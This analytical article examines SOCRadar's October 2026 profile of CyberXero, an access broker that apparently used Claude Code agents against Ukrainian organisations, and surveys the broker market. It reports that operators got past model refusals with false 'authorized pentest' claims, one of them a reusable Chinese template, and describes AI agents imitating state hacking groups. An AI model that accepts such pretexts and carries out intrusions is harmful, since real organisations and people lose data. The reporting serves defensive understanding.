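# SOCRadar's profile of CyberXero, a Russian-speaking initial access broker

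## The October 2026 report and how the actor was found

In October 2026, the security company SOCRadar described CyberXero, a threat actor (a person or group behind a set of attacks on computer systems). SOCRadar judges that CyberXero is a Russian-speaking criminal working as an initial access broker, someone who breaks into networks and sells access to others instead of carrying out the final crime. The company learned of the operation because the actor had left a working folder publicly readable on the internet.

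The report got a good deal of press because of both the victims and the actor's tools, and The Hacker News mentioned both in the headline of *CyberXero Uses Claude Code in Campaign That Stole Over 628,000 Ukrainian Records* (2026). The actor had taken personal records from four Ukrainian organisations and used Claude Code, a program from the AI company Anthropic that lets a language model write code and run commands on the user's machine.

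### SOCRadar and its claims

SOCRadar sells threat intelligence, which is information about who is attacking whom, how, and where the stolen goods turn up. Its home page, SOCRadar's *Extended Threat Intelligence Platform*, advertises monitoring of criminal markets, forums and Telegram channels for customers' leaked passwords, a continuously updated map of their internet-exposed machines, and alerts when somebody impersonates their brand. The company markets to energy companies and utilities, among other industries. It publishes research like the CyberXero profile for free on its blog, and visitors to the site can also request a demo.

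So the firm has something to gain from a memorable adversary. That makes outside confirmation worth looking for, though it is no reason to disbelieve the firm, since vendors produce much of what the public knows about criminal hackers. There was little confirmation in the first week. Дунаев (2026), in *Утечка данных 628 тысяч украинцев* ("Data leak of 628,000 Ukrainians"), an article on the Russian-language news site Glavpost, noted on 13 October that neither the affected companies nor Ukraine's cyber agencies had commented in public. The article dates SOCRadar's report to 6 October, which fits with The Hacker News's mention on 12 October of a report from the week before.

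Without the technical detail, the profile comes down to six claims about the attacker:

- One actor runs the whole operation.
- The actor speaks Russian.
- The motive is money.
- The trade is initial access: breaking in and selling the entry.
- The activity goes back at least to July 2026.
- It was still going on when the report came out.

Claims like these are attribution, a reasoned judgement about who carried out an attack, in as much detail as the evidence allows. The detail here is fairly limited, since the list doesn't identify a person, a country of residence or an employer. A Russian speaker may not be a Russian citizen or live in Russia.

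SOCRadar went further in its report on an earlier campaign against Ukraine's defence and aerospace sector. It had high confidence that a "Russia-nexus actor" was responsible, citing methods that overlapped with those of two known groups, activity in the Moscow time zone, and Russian text in the attacker's command history. The security firm CloudSEK examined an operator with a very similar record (Ukrainian defence and aerospace targets, stolen source code, and the same remote-control tool, Sliver). It judged with equal confidence that the operator was a Russian-speaking access broker, and thought the best explanation for the Ukrainian work was a criminal contractor selling to state buyers. Both firms were working from folders that an attacker had left open. Such material evidently leaves room for interpretation, so readers need to know a firm's grounds to judge its conclusions. The press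 accounts of CyberXero mostly repeat SOCRadar's conclusions without the grounds, though Дунаев softens one conclusion by writing that the group "apparently" prepares access for resale.

### What was in the folder

SOCRadar based its profile on an exposed directory it came across on a web server. When a browser asks a server for a folder instead of a page, the server can reply with a list of links to everything inside. Sites that distribute free software do this on purpose. If nobody has set a login, anyone with the address can open any file. According to The Hacker News, the list SOCRadar found led into the live working directory of the Linux workstation from which the attacker ran the operation.

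It contained six kinds of files: AI session logs, scripts with plaintext tokens, exploitation toolkits, reconnaissance output, settings for AI agents, and data taken from victims. Some are much stronger evidence than others.

The session logs are unusual evidence because they show what the attacker told the AI to do. A coding agent such as Claude Code keeps a transcript of each session, with the user's typed instructions, the model's replies and the commands that ran. SOCRadar presumably learned from these transcripts that the operator told the agent it was performing an authorised penetration test (a break-in that a system's owner has ordered to find weak points) on the operator's own infrastructure. Дунаев adds that the model refused several malicious tasks, including installing a backdoor. CloudSEK found a similar false claim in a different attacker's transcripts, where the operator pasted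 in a reusable "authorized pentest" text in Chinese to get past the model's refusals.

In logs of this sort, the typed prompts are good evidence of what the operator wanted, but the agent's replies don't reliably show what it did. A language model can generate a report of a success that never happened, so a break-in claimed in a transcript needs other evidence, such as the command's output or the stolen file.

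The operator had divided the work in the agent settings among 51 specialised agents, by The Hacker News's count, with jobs that ran from scanning to the steps that follow a successful break-in. The scripts also contained readable tokens, which are long strings of characters that a program presents to an online service in place of a password. A careful programmer stores them apart from the code, encrypted or at least out of sight. A token belongs to an account, and an account may lead to other machines, so exposed tokens can help an analyst get from a single folder to a map of the whole set-up. SOCRadar drew such a map from the folder, with eight linked nodes that include the workstation, a scanner for finding targets, servers that hold the attack files, and infrastructure for making money. The press accounts do not trace the individual links.

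Toolkits and scan results prove less than their volume suggests. Having an attack tool shows capability, and many of these tools are public. An organisation can appear in reconnaissance output without having lost anything, because the output only records what the attackers looked at. Дунаев distinguishes four Ukrainian organisations that lost data from seven energy and utility companies that the attackers scouted without a confirmed break-in.

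Some of the records do show entry, because they document the planting of web shells. A web shell is a small program that an intruder hides among the files on a hacked web server and later uses to run commands there by sending web requests. CyberXero placed 32 of them in 61 seconds in a single automated run. A web shell that SOCRadar analyzed from another campaign let its owner browse and manage the server's files and execute code. The commands usually travel in the web address or the body of the request, where a defender who reads the server's logs has some chance of noticing them. Microsoft (2026) described a less noticeable kind on Linux servers, which receives its commands through cookies, the small pieces of data a browser sends with each request, and stays inactive while ordinary visitors use the site.

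Copying data out of a victim's systems, called exfiltration, is often hard to establish from the victim's side, because the originals are still in place and the only trace may be a rise in network traffic. A copy in the attacker's own folder largely establishes that the data was taken. It leaves some doubt about who took it, because criminals buy and swap stolen databases, and a broker might hold one that somebody else extracted. The logs found beside the stolen data can reduce that doubt by showing the extraction taking place. The Hacker News describes the exfiltration from the four Ukrainian organisations as confirmed.

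The folder is a valuable source because its owner did not write it to persuade an audience, unlike a ransom note or a forum advertisement. But it covers only what passed through this machine, and only for as long as the files survived. A deal struck in a private chat on a phone would leave nothing there.

### Why attackers leave folders open

Attackers who leave their own servers open do so mostly for convenience. They constantly have to move files. A newly hacked server must fetch the next tool, and stolen data has to travel between the attacker's own machines. The quickest way is a small file server that comes with the programming language Python. One short command turns the user's current folder into a website with a clickable list of files and no login. A login would be a nuisance, because every hacked machine would then need the password too.

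People expose files by accident when they run that command in the wrong folder or forget to stop the server afterwards. The server shares everything in the folder where it was started, including subfolders, so starting it a few levels too high can expose much more than a single tool. In the defence and aerospace case, SOCRadar found a plain Python server exposing more than 8,400 files, including session logs and stolen credentials, and called it a "single misconfiguration" that had revealed fourteen months of the attacker's work. In the case with the Chinese prompt text, CloudSEK reported that the operator had made an entire home folder public.

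Such finds are common enough that CyberXero's lapse needs no special explanation. *WP-SHELLSTORM Exposed* (Underhill, 2026) reported that SOCRadar also found a criminal group's server that had been open for about three weeks, also because of a simple mistake. In April 2026 The DFIR Report (2026), a publication that reconstructs intrusions, described another exposed server, which held victims' credentials, payroll records and personnel records, and whose logs pointed to more than 900 confirmed compromises. *SmokeLoader Malware Found in Open Directories Targeting Ukraine’s Auto & Banking Industries*, from the security firm Hunt.io, described two open folders from which an attacker was distributing malware and the decoy documents meant to trick people into running it. The attacker was using those folders to deliver the files, and the mistake was letting strangers see the list of what they held.

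It is unclear from the press accounts which of these slips exposed CyberXero. Either a forgotten file server or an ordinary misconfigured web server would be consistent with them.

Дунаев writes that the operation came to light almost by chance. That is fair for this folder but slightly misleading about the method, because security firms deliberately search for open directories. Hunt.io runs a service called Attack Capture for this purpose. *Inside a Russian-Speaking Operator's Toolkit for Compromising Ukrainian IP Cameras* (2026) describes how the service found an open folder containing an attacker's scripts and command history in late May 2026. The firm notified Ukraine's computer emergency team, CERT-UA, on 30 July and published seven days later. Because this method finds only attackers careless enough to leave a directory open, CyberXero's habits may be a poor guide to those of access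 brokers in general.

### Where the name comes from

SOCRadar appears to have coined the name "CyberXero", although it sounds like something a hacker might call himself. The Hacker News describes the broker as "codenamed" CyberXero, a verb usually used for labels that analysts assign. SOCRadar's campaign page, *OPERATION TALKED*, uses the same word for the name the company gave the defence and aerospace operation. The evidence is thin because it rests on one verb in a news story. Analysts also sometimes build a codename from a word in the attacker's files, such as a user name or script title, and the press accounts don't rule that out here.

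The difference between the two sorts of name matters because a handle is one the criminal picks and trades under. Customers recognise it and attach complaints and praise to it, and an investigator can search for it on forums and perhaps follow it back for years. SOCRadar has written about one such man, who calls himself "KING" and sells a paid course in hacking WordPress sites to a community of about 295 people.

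A codename records an analyst's decision that certain pieces of evidence belong together, and that decision can change. For example, the security company Trend Micro could not tell whether the similarities between two 2026 campaigns were a coincidence, so it gave the newer one a separate label, SHADOW-AETHER-064, alongside the existing SHADOW-AETHER-040. Analysts could later merge the two labels or split one of them if new evidence warranted it.

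The same attackers can have both names they chose and names others gave them. InternetUA's *Anthropic зірвала масштабну російську кібершпигунську кампанію проти України* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on a spying campaign that Anthropic had disrupted, gives three names, only the last of which an attacker chose: GTG-20006, Anthropic's label for the activity; Midnight Blizzard, the established name of the Russian hacking group to which Anthropic connects it; and JackPoterz, the alias of one of the operators.

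A day after The Hacker News wrote about a codenamed broker, Дунаев opened his article with "the Russian-speaking hacker group CyberXero", as if a group had chosen that name for itself. The codename is not evidence of whether the actor is a group or one person with a lot of software. It is also not much help in looking for the broker's customers. If SOCRadar coined the word, a search of the criminal forums for "CyberXero" should find no advertisements from before October 2026, even if the actor had been selling there all summer under another name.

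## The evidence for one Russian-speaking actor, active since July 2026

### One actor

The claim that one actor runs the whole operation depends on how SOCRadar linked the eight machines on its map. Besides the machines already mentioned, The Hacker News lists a provisioning server, which sets up other machines, and a control server for Cobalt Strike, a commercial attack-simulation program that criminals use for real attacks. Press accounts describe the map but not the evidence for each link, and some kinds of link would be much stronger evidence than others.

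A stored login is a strong connection between two machines. If a script on the workstation holds a working token for the provisioning server, whoever used the workstation could also send commands to that server. Scan results in the workstation's folder are weaker evidence, because criminals trade lists of vulnerable sites and the scanner may belong to somebody else. Two servers that run the same program or are rented from the same hosting company may have nothing else in common. SOCRadar found readable tokens in the operator's scripts, so it could have drawn strong connections between some machines, but it is unclear whether the tokens covered all eight.

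CloudSEK had a similar problem with its Russian-speaking broker, who broke into companies for profit and also collected material on Ukraine's defence industry. It concluded that the same operator did both, mainly because both kinds of work ran through the same rented server, control server and tunnels. CloudSEK could also follow the work from one kind of target to the other in a timestamped record of the operator's commands. It counted the shared toolkit as well, but that adds little because most of the exploits (programs that take advantage of a particular flaw) were unmodified public copies, and several still carried their original authors' credit lines.

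The same caution applies to CyberXero's tools. On the Cobalt Strike server, the operator ran PentAGI, an open-source program that uses AI agents to run penetration tests autonomously. Anyone can download PentAGI, and Cobalt Strike is so common in intrusions that finding it on two servers is almost no evidence that they have the same owner.

SOCRadar could also have mistaken a shared server for the operator's own. Criminals often rent machines, and a rented server that stores attack files for one customer may store them for others. In that case, some of the eight machines, or some of the attacks launched from them, would belong to other people. The workstation is less likely to have been shared, because its folder held the AI session logs, the agent settings and the stolen data together, and few criminals would share all of that with people they don't know. The core of the case for a single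 actor would therefore probably hold even if one or two outlying machines belonged to someone else. But if the infrastructure for making money belonged to a customer, or to a criminal service that the operator paid for, SOCRadar would need to reconsider its account of how the operator earns a living.

It is harder to rule out several people working together, because a login identifies an account, and partners can share an account or take turns at a keyboard. CyberXero's work would divide easily between two people, since one campaign is automated and worldwide and the other has hand-picked Ukrainian targets. CyberXero also has two separate AI set-ups, with Claude Code and its 51 agents on the workstation and PentAGI on the Cobalt Strike server. Two partners with different habits might have built them, or one person doing two different jobs.

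The size of the operation is weak evidence of how many people run it. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report on criminals and spies who used the company's models, describes a French-speaking operator known as "frkoo" who worked alone. This person used ten rented cloud machines to download 1.8 million Android apps and search the code for passwords and keys that the developers had left in it. A single operation can also include people who work quite differently. The same report covers several groups of suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a collective known for stealing data and demanding payment. The groups seemed to have their own tools and routines, but Anthropic treated them as parts of one operation because their methods and aims matched.

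Session logs may be the best evidence on whether CyberXero is one person. The Hacker News' *Russian-Speaking Hacker Uses Google Gemini CLI to Control Botnet* (2026) describes a "solo" attacker called bandcampro, known from 200 session logs of Google's command-line AI assistant. With that many sessions, an analyst can check whether the same phrasing and spelling mistakes recur, and whether the user remembers the previous day's events. Partners would probably leave some sign of a handover. SOCRadar had similar logs from CyberXero's workstation and may have checked them this way, though the press accounts don't mention it.

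For now, it seems safest to read "one actor" as a claim about control. Somebody at that workstation could direct the attacks and collect the results. It is unclear whether this was one person or a small crew, but the difference matters little to a victim. It would matter more to the police and to anyone trying to work out whether the worldwide and Ukrainian campaigns have the same purpose.

### Active since July 2026

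SOCRadar assesses that CyberXero has been active since "at least" July 2026, according to The Hacker News, so the actor may have started earlier. July is presumably the date of the earliest trace that SOCRadar trusts, but it's unclear from the press accounts whether that trace was a log entry, a file date or something from outside the folder.

The earliest surviving trace can be much younger than the operation, because people replace their computers and delete old files, and some programs delete old session records automatically. File dates can also be misleading. On Linux, an ordinary copy of a file gets the date of copying, so if the operator moved a folder to a new machine in July, the work could appear to have begun in July. A file date can also be too early, because a tool unpacked from a downloaded archive may keep its author's date, which could be years before the attacker obtained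 it. Session logs are better for dating than loose files, since each instruction normally has its own timestamp.

The logs cover only a limited period, so they don't establish how long an actor has been active. The bandcampro logs, for example, run from 19 March to 21 April 2026, about five weeks.

CloudSEK's broker shows how a short record can hide an actor's earlier activity. The files in that case went back to mid-2025. In January 2026 the operator forged a login ticket, valid for ten years, on the network of an Italian company that supplies safety systems for ships. The work against Ukrainian defence and aerospace came late in the record, and the experiments with AI tools came in its final weeks. If the operator had switched servers shortly before the discovery and CloudSEK had found only the new one, the files would have shown an AI user with a strong interest in Ukraine and no earlier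 history, and CloudSEK would have missed most of the commercial break-ins. The public evidence on CyberXero looks rather similar, so it would be unwise to treat the actor as a newcomer.

July 2026, the month to which SOCRadar traces CyberXero, might also stand out because attackers in general were increasingly exploiting wp2shell, a pair of WordPress flaws (CVE-2026-63030 and CVE-2026-60137). CyberXero's automated campaign relied partly on these flaws. The Hacker News reported on their growing exploitation that month, so they were public by then at the latest.

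The actor may have entered the business, or at least begun attacking WordPress sites on a large scale, because of the flaws. A public flaw in very widely used software is an obvious opportunity for someone with an automated scanner. But an established attacker would have added wp2shell to the toolkit at the same time, leaving the same traces in July. The wp2shell break-ins can't have begun before the flaws were disclosed, unless the actor already knew about them, but the disclosure date doesn't show when the actor began using other methods.

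One of those was a flaw in Support Board, a WordPress plugin for customer chat, which lets an attacker use a web request to send commands to a site's database. Its catalogue number, CVE-2026-4815, is much lower than the wp2shell numbers, which suggests it was catalogued earlier, although organisations receive the numbers in blocks, so the order is only rough. Attackers can keep using an old flaw on sites that haven't been updated, so CyberXero may have first used this one in February or in September. The timing of wp2shell also doesn't show when the Ukrainian campaign took place, because the actor did the reconnaissance and break-ins by hand and may have used other routes.

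A setup with eight machines and 51 agents is no longer good evidence that CyberXero has been active for more than three months. A capable beginner could have built it over a summer. Anthropic now reports that sophistication "has stopped being a reliable signal of who is behind an operation". It is no longer a reliable signal of experience either. In November 2025, the company described how a suspected state-sponsored group let AI carry out most of the steps of its attacks. It says public frameworks such as PentAGI now give much of the same capability to anyone who downloads them.

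### Russian-speaking

Many people in Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine speak Russian as their first language, including in Kharkiv, where CyberXero targeted a heating company. So even if the operator speaks Russian, that doesn't distinguish them from the victims or establish their citizenship, where they live or whether they work for a government.

The press accounts include neither SOCRadar's grounds for the claim nor its level of confidence. The only instruction to the AI that The Hacker News quotes, in which the operator claims to be running an "authorized pentest on my own infrastructure", is in English. This is only weak evidence against the operator being a Russian speaker, because SOCRadar may have translated the instruction, the operator may have thought that English works better with the model, and plenty of Russian speakers write to software in English.

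CloudSEK's report on the broker it profiled can serve as a standard because it sets out its evidence. Everything the operator had personally written was in Russian: tool documentation, scanner menus, the output of batch target-checking scripts, and campaign logs. The operator's own writing matters here because the folder was full of other people's code, and a Russian menu in a bought program would only show the seller's language.

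CloudSEK also found fragments of Cyrillic in the middle of typed commands. Russian speakers who work with computers often switch between Latin and Cyrillic keyboard layouts, and sometimes they forget to switch. The common Linux command "ls", which lists the files in a folder, comes out as "ды" if the Russian layout is on. The same keys produce "ді" on the standard Ukrainian layout, so the slip can also narrow down the language slightly. An attacker could fake this, but most people don't plant typing errors in a command history that they expect nobody to read.

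The firm's evidence on location was weaker. The operator was most active in the evening, Moscow time, and used a private tunnel that ended on infrastructure CloudSEK considered consistent with this. But Minsk and Istanbul are on the same time as Moscow all year, and Kyiv is from late March to late October. All of CyberXero's documented activity falls within those months, so even a perfect record of its working hours couldn't be used to distinguish Moscow from Kyiv. Activity times are also a poor guide to location if the operator sleeps late or leaves software running overnight.

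Based on all of this evidence, CloudSEK concluded with high confidence that the operator spoke Russian. It had only moderate-to-high confidence that the Ukrainian work was state-nexus, meaning it appears to serve a government, and declined to name an intelligence service.

Target lists can also provide clues. *Russian-speaking hackers used AI assistant for cyberattacks on companies*, a Ukrainian news article, reports CloudSEK's findings on another attacker, who worked with the Aurora extortion group and hit more than 20 organisations in nine countries between April and July 2026. The attacker kept plans and session notes in Russian inside Cursor, an AI coding tool. For several months, the target lists also contained no addresses from the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics that includes Russia. Criminals who live in the region often avoid attacking targets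 there so that the local police don't pursue them.

Someone with access to CyberXero's files could run the same check. Its software scanned 4,708 targets in a single run. If even 1% of the world's WordPress sites were Russian, a random list of that length would include about 47 of them, so a list with none would suggest that someone had removed them. The press accounts report confirmed victims in Ukraine, Poland, China and the Netherlands. That list is too short to infer anything from Russia's absence, particularly as it covers only successful attacks. An attacker who spares Russian sites may also be doing so out of caution, not because they work for a government.

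### What AI-written files do to the clues

Analysts used to infer a programmer's language largely from the comments, error messages and names in the code. AI now writes much of that text. BI.ZONE's *Forbidden Hyena hacktivists use AI‑generated scripts against Russian companies* describes scripts that the Russian security firm found on an attack server and recognised as AI-generated. The scripts had many detailed comments, readable variable names and leftover debugging messages, and their creator had not tried to disguise the code. These features suggest that a model wrote the scripts, but they do not help identify the person who asked for them.

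AI-written text makes language weaker evidence of who is behind a tool. A Russian speaker who asks for a tool in English will get fluent English comments, without the odd grammar that might once have revealed the writer's first language. Someone who knows no Russian can get faultless Russian documentation in seconds. Russian text in a tool's manual is one of the stronger items in CloudSEK's list, but it would be weaker evidence if an AI agent wrote the manuals, as may well have happened in CyberXero's folder.

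The typed instructions partly make up for the loss, because the operator now writes to the AI all day, usually quickly and in whatever language comes easily. Private plans and session notes like those of the Aurora operator are also good evidence, even if the AI typed them, because the operator had to be able to read them. The main risk is being misled by copied text. Templates like the Chinese "authorized pentest" text that CloudSEK recovered can circulate, so one in Chinese may only show that its user found it somewhere. An irritated one-line correction in the middle of a session would be better evidence than a polished paragraph at the start. Keyboard slips also remain useful, although they get rarer as agents type more of the commands.

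Deliberate deception seems unlikely in CyberXero's case, although it is possible and AI has made it easy. An attacker could plant clues to frame a Russian speaker without also exposing working tokens, stolen data and most of a criminal enterprise.

Analysts also identify attackers by the techniques they use and the order in which they use them. In *Synthetic APTs*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2026) tested how this method is affected when AI carries out the attacks. Several of them work at Alias Robotics, a Spanish company that makes AI agents for cybersecurity, and they used the company's framework. They told agents to imitate five well-known state-linked groups, including Russia's APT28 and APT29 and North Korea's Lazarus Group. Each agent's instructions came from the group's page in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques. All the agents used the same model,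 Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

The agents attacked two simulated networks, one modelled on a company and the other on a pair of critical organisations, while another AI defended. Five groups, two networks and two defending models made 20 experiments, each about six hours long. The attackers won all ten experiments on the company network. On the other network, which had much stricter internal barriers, every experiment ended in a successful defence or a stalemate.

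In all 20 experiments, the agents began by scanning the network, identifying the running services and guessing passwords, whichever group they were imitating. A defender who saw only these steps could not have told the supposed groups apart. Differences appeared only after an agent had got well inside, which happened only on the company network. In eight of the ten experiments there, the agents also took over the defenders' management software and used it to run commands, which none of the five profiles had told them to do.

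Balassone and colleagues find the study's second result more alarming. On the company network, between 55% and 80% of the techniques the agents used appeared in the official profile of the group they were imitating. The best match was APT29, with 33 techniques out of 41, and the worst was Lazarus, with 21 out of 38. Balassone and colleagues argue that this is close enough for somebody to mistake the imitation for the real group. That seems too strong, because the profiles are long and include many techniques that most intruders use, so an attack with no disguise would also score fairly well. Judging the imitation would require comparing the score against the assigned group with the scores against the other four. An experienced analyst might also notice that the agents did none of the phishing that real groups use to get in, wrote no custom malware and didn't cover their tracks.

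The finding about similar openings is more reliable, though it comes from one model and mostly from one framework. A preliminary trial on a different framework reproduced the distinctive later behaviour for two of the five groups. The study didn't test language, working hours or stored logins, so it doesn't affect SOCRadar's claim that the actor speaks Russian. It is more relevant to the claim that there is only one actor. Similar techniques in the worldwide and Ukrainian campaigns would be weak evidence that one actor ran both, because unrelated attackers who use the same AI model may also behave alike. Tokens that open the same servers are stronger evidence, because using the same model wouldn't explain them.

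### How a case for a state group differs

Anthropic linked one Russian-speaking user of Claude to a government, in the case it labels GTG-20006. That case and CyberXero's both involved Claude Code, Ukrainian targets and at least one Russian-speaking operator, but Anthropic based the government link on other evidence.

The first piece of evidence is GTG-20006's choice of victims. It targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and Europe, including ministries, embassies, defence and intelligence bodies, think tanks and arms companies. It copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components, then stole the development kit for a drone's vision system and spent several days taking it apart to learn how it worked. It also hijacked WhatsApp accounts, with at least two former high-level Ukrainian officials among the targets, and turned off read receipts so that the owners wouldn't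 notice. A spy service would want nearly all of this, while a criminal could perhaps find a buyer for some of it.

The group's methods were also distinctive. Its agents kept rebuilding its own Windows malware until security products no longer detected it. It also broke into at least three companies that run hotel Wi-Fi and redirected guests' traffic to its own servers. Microsoft had separately described the same hotel technique and, according to The Insider's *Russia-linked hackers used Claude agents to target Ukraine* (2026), linked the attackers to Midnight Blizzard. The United States and Britain had earlier tied Midnight Blizzard to the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service. The link between Anthropic's user and the SVR therefore has two steps, first to Midnight Blizzard and then to the agency, and relies on different organisations for different parts.

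Anthropic calls its attribution "consistent with public reporting linking the actor to Midnight Blizzard" but doesn't say that its own evidence proves the link. The Russian language is a minor part of the argument. Anthropic mentions it when describing one operator, JackPoterz, but bases the state connection on his methods and targets.

Nothing comparable is public about CyberXero. SOCRadar doesn't match it with a known group, and any criminal can get the tools described in press accounts. The worldwide campaign was ordinary crime, aimed at payment data and access to websites. The Ukrainian campaign is more ambiguous, because a state at war with Ukraine would want access to Ukrainian energy companies. The bulk theft of personal records doesn't show whether a criminal or a state was responsible, because spies steal them too. GTG-20006 took more than 300,000 national identity records from a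 government technology authority in North Africa. The evidence therefore gives no good reason to call CyberXero a state actor, but it doesn't rule out that a state was a customer.

### Outside confirmation

Nobody outside SOCRadar seems to have publicly confirmed any part of the profile. CERT-UA, the victims and Anthropic have apparently made no statement about it, and no other security firm appears to have published its own analysis. The many news stories repeat one report, so they aren't independent evidence.

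The victims' silence isn't strong evidence against SOCRadar's profile, because a company that has lost customer records has reasons to keep quiet, and an energy company in wartime has more. Some of the background has independent support. Attackers other than CyberXero were exploiting wp2shell in July, and Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, published a notice about the flaws in Support Board. These facts make the break-ins SOCRadar describes plausible, but they don't connect them to anyone.

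The four Ukrainian organisations could compare the stolen records with their own databases and look in their server logs for the dates of entry, which might give a more precise start date than "at least July". The Hacker News published the address of the exposed server, so a firm that regularly scans the internet could look up when the machine first appeared and what it was running.

Anthropic is probably in the best position to test the claims about the person. Its account records should cover the sessions logged on the workstation, and might show when the operator began, what language the instructions were in and how many people seemed to be giving them. Anthropic's September report covers activity it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, so the company could already have encountered this operator and used its own label for them, though no public source makes that connection.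 Account records may not identify the operator, however. In one of the ShinyHunters cases in the report, the attacker worked for about three weeks with an AI access key stolen from another company, so the account would have been in the victim's name.

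## What an initial access broker sells

SOCRadar calls CyberXero an initial access broker, a term that only fits an intruder who breaks into computer systems, keeps the access usable, and sells it to someone else. The term doesn't cover a thief who breaks in and uses the access personally, or a spy who passes access to a colleague for free.

Access becomes worthless if the victim closes the hole or changes the password, so a broker often adds a second, hidden way in that should last until a buyer turns up. Cisco Talos, the threat research group of the networking company Cisco, has seen many such groups do this. Talos counts an intruder who routinely hands over access as a broker, even one who also explores the network or copies some files, as long as the aim is to pass the access on. The access also has to lead into the target's own network. Talos objects to using the term for machines that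 attackers merely use as equipment for a campaign, which matters for hacked websites.

### From break-in to handover

Cisco Talos reconstructed one transfer in detail, at a critical infrastructure company in 2023. It calls the broker ToyMaker.

A broker normally picks a weakness first, then looks for victims who have it. The broker ToyMaker usually gets in through a known flaw in an internet-facing server whose owner hasn't installed the fix. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026), the annual report of Google's incident response business, describes other brokers who use phishing emails, malicious advertisements and hacked websites to build up an inventory of networks.

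Once inside, the broker has to find out what there is to sell. ToyMaker ran a few Windows commands that list the machine's users, its network settings and the members of the most powerful administrator group. The results affect the price because company computers usually belong to a domain, a network in which central servers hold everyone's accounts. An ordinary domain account can often log in to many machines, while a domain administrator can control nearly all of them. A broker can look up the company's revenue online to judge its size.

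ToyMaker then created an administrator account called "support" and used a free forensic tool to copy the machine's memory, which contained passwords. It installed its own backdoor two days after the break-in and stopped work within a week. Talos saw no theft of the company's files.

To sell access publicly, a broker advertises on a criminal forum. According to Mandiant, the advertisement gives the victim's location, industry and revenue and the type of access. Sellers leave out the victim's name because the victim or a security firm might read the forum and fix the vulnerability, or a rival might use it to break in. For example, an advertisement might offer a remote login to a German machinery maker with revenue of $80 million. A buyer can judge the price from these details, but the seller hopes they aren't enough to identify the company.

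The buyer therefore has to pay for something unseen. Sellers commonly send a screenshot with the company's name blacked out, or the output of commands like ToyMaker's. Some forums also offer escrow, in which an administrator holds the money until the buyer has logged in. Buyers usually pay in cryptocurrency. The seller then hands over an address and a password, or control of a backdoor.

Nothing happened at ToyMaker's victim for about three weeks. Then someone working with Cactus, a ransomware group, logged in with passwords ToyMaker had stolen. This second intruder used different tools and didn't use ToyMaker's backdoor. Talos has medium confidence that ToyMaker is a financially motivated broker, based on its short stay, the lack of data theft and the handover to Cactus. Talos reported no advertisement or payment. Investigators inside a victim's network can often see one intruder follow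 another but not the deal between them, which takes place elsewhere.

Many brokers don't need to advertise. Mandiant describes ransomware groups that post their own requests for access in particular countries and offer the intruder a share of the profits, typically 20–50%. Some of these groups say they won't buy access to healthcare, government or critical infrastructure because of the risks. Other intruders have a standing partnership with one group. Some charge customers to install the customers' malware before breaking in anywhere.

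### Prices

Most published prices are asking prices that researchers collect from criminal forums. *Initial Access Brokers have Shifted to High-Value Targets and Premium Pricing* (2026), by the American security company Rapid7, covers 530 sale threads on five forums in the second half of 2025, with an average asking price of $113,275. A year earlier, Rapid7 had found an average of $2,726.

The increase probably comes mostly from a change in the sample. The earlier study covered three forums (Exploit, XSS and BreachForums). Rapid7 then added DarkForums and RAMP, which supplied 81% of the new threads. The average price on RAMP, an invitation-only market, was almost $6,400. If nearly every thread named a price, sellers on DarkForums must have asked for about $260,000 on average for the overall average to reach $113,275. Yet Rapid7 describes DarkForums as a place for low- to mid-tier access.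 A few unrealistically high asking prices could account for most of the total.

Payment records also cast doubt on the average. If all 530 offers had sold at the average price of $113,275, they would have brought in about $60 million in six months. The Record reported that Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, saw about $14 million in payments to access brokers, much the same as in previous years. Chainalysis can only count payments to accounts it has linked to brokers, so the true total is presumably higher. Even so, buyers seem unlikely to have paid anything close to the advertised prices.

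A typical sale is much cheaper. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybercriminals Exploit Low-Cost Initial Access Broker Market* reports that 39% of the sales in Rapid7's 2024 sample fell between $500 and $1,000, so a minority of expensive offers must have pulled up the average. The Record also cites Darkweb IQ, a cybercrime prevention firm, which describes an oversupply of access and says the average price fell from about $1,400 in 2023 to $439 in 2026.

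| Average price | Period | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Just over $2,700 | July–December 2024 | Asking prices on three forums (Infosecurity Magazine, citing Rapid7) |
| $113,275 | July–December 2025 | Asking prices on five forums (Rapid7) |
| Almost $6,400 | July–December 2025 | Asking prices on RAMP alone (Rapid7) |
| $439 | 2026 | Access to a victim, by Darkweb IQ's estimate (The Record) |

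Sellers cite the victim's revenue to justify their asking prices, since a richer company can pay a larger ransom. But price and revenue are only loosely related. On Exploit, the average claimed revenue fell from about $314 million to $58 million between Rapid7's two samples, while the average asking price rose to six times its earlier level. The revenue figures are also unreliable because they come from the brokers' own online research.

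Greater rights should raise the price too, because they save the buyer work. A buyer with a domain administrator's login can start turning off backups and spreading ransomware almost at once. Where sellers in the 2025 sample stated the rights, 43% offered an ordinary domain account, 32% a domain administrator's account and 12.5% an administrator's account on a single machine. Nobody offered an ordinary account on a single machine, which Rapid7 takes as a sign that such accounts have little resale value.

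The United States accounted for 31% of listings, far more than any other country. Access to American victims may well sell for more, since many are wealthy companies, but we can't tell that from a count of listings. Government was the most advertised sector, at 14%, even though some ransomware groups refuse to buy government access. Other buyers may want it for spying or for the records, or it may just be hard to sell.

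Rapid7 found 29 types of access for sale. The most common, at 21% of offers, was Remote Desktop Protocol (RDP), which lets someone operate a Windows computer remotely. Logins to a virtual private network (VPN), an encrypted connection into a company's internal network, made up 13%. Another 11% were for RDWeb, a web page where employees open their work desktop or programs. Staff ordinarily use all three to work from home, so a buyer who uses them can look like an employee.

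Forum samples record only asking prices, and a seller can lie, repeat an offer or never find a buyer. A few people can also dominate a forum. Two users posted 79% of the RAMP threads that Rapid7 analysed, so the average price there largely reflects those two users' pricing.

Private sales don't appear in these samples, and they seem to be growing. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* reports that one group passed access to another in 9% of Mandiant's investigations in 2025, up from 4% in 2022. It also says that these intruders now commonly bypass the forums. A broker with regular customers would probably offer them the best access first, and the forums would then show more of what was left. A broker who works for a share of the ransom has no asking price to record.

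### The delay before ransomware

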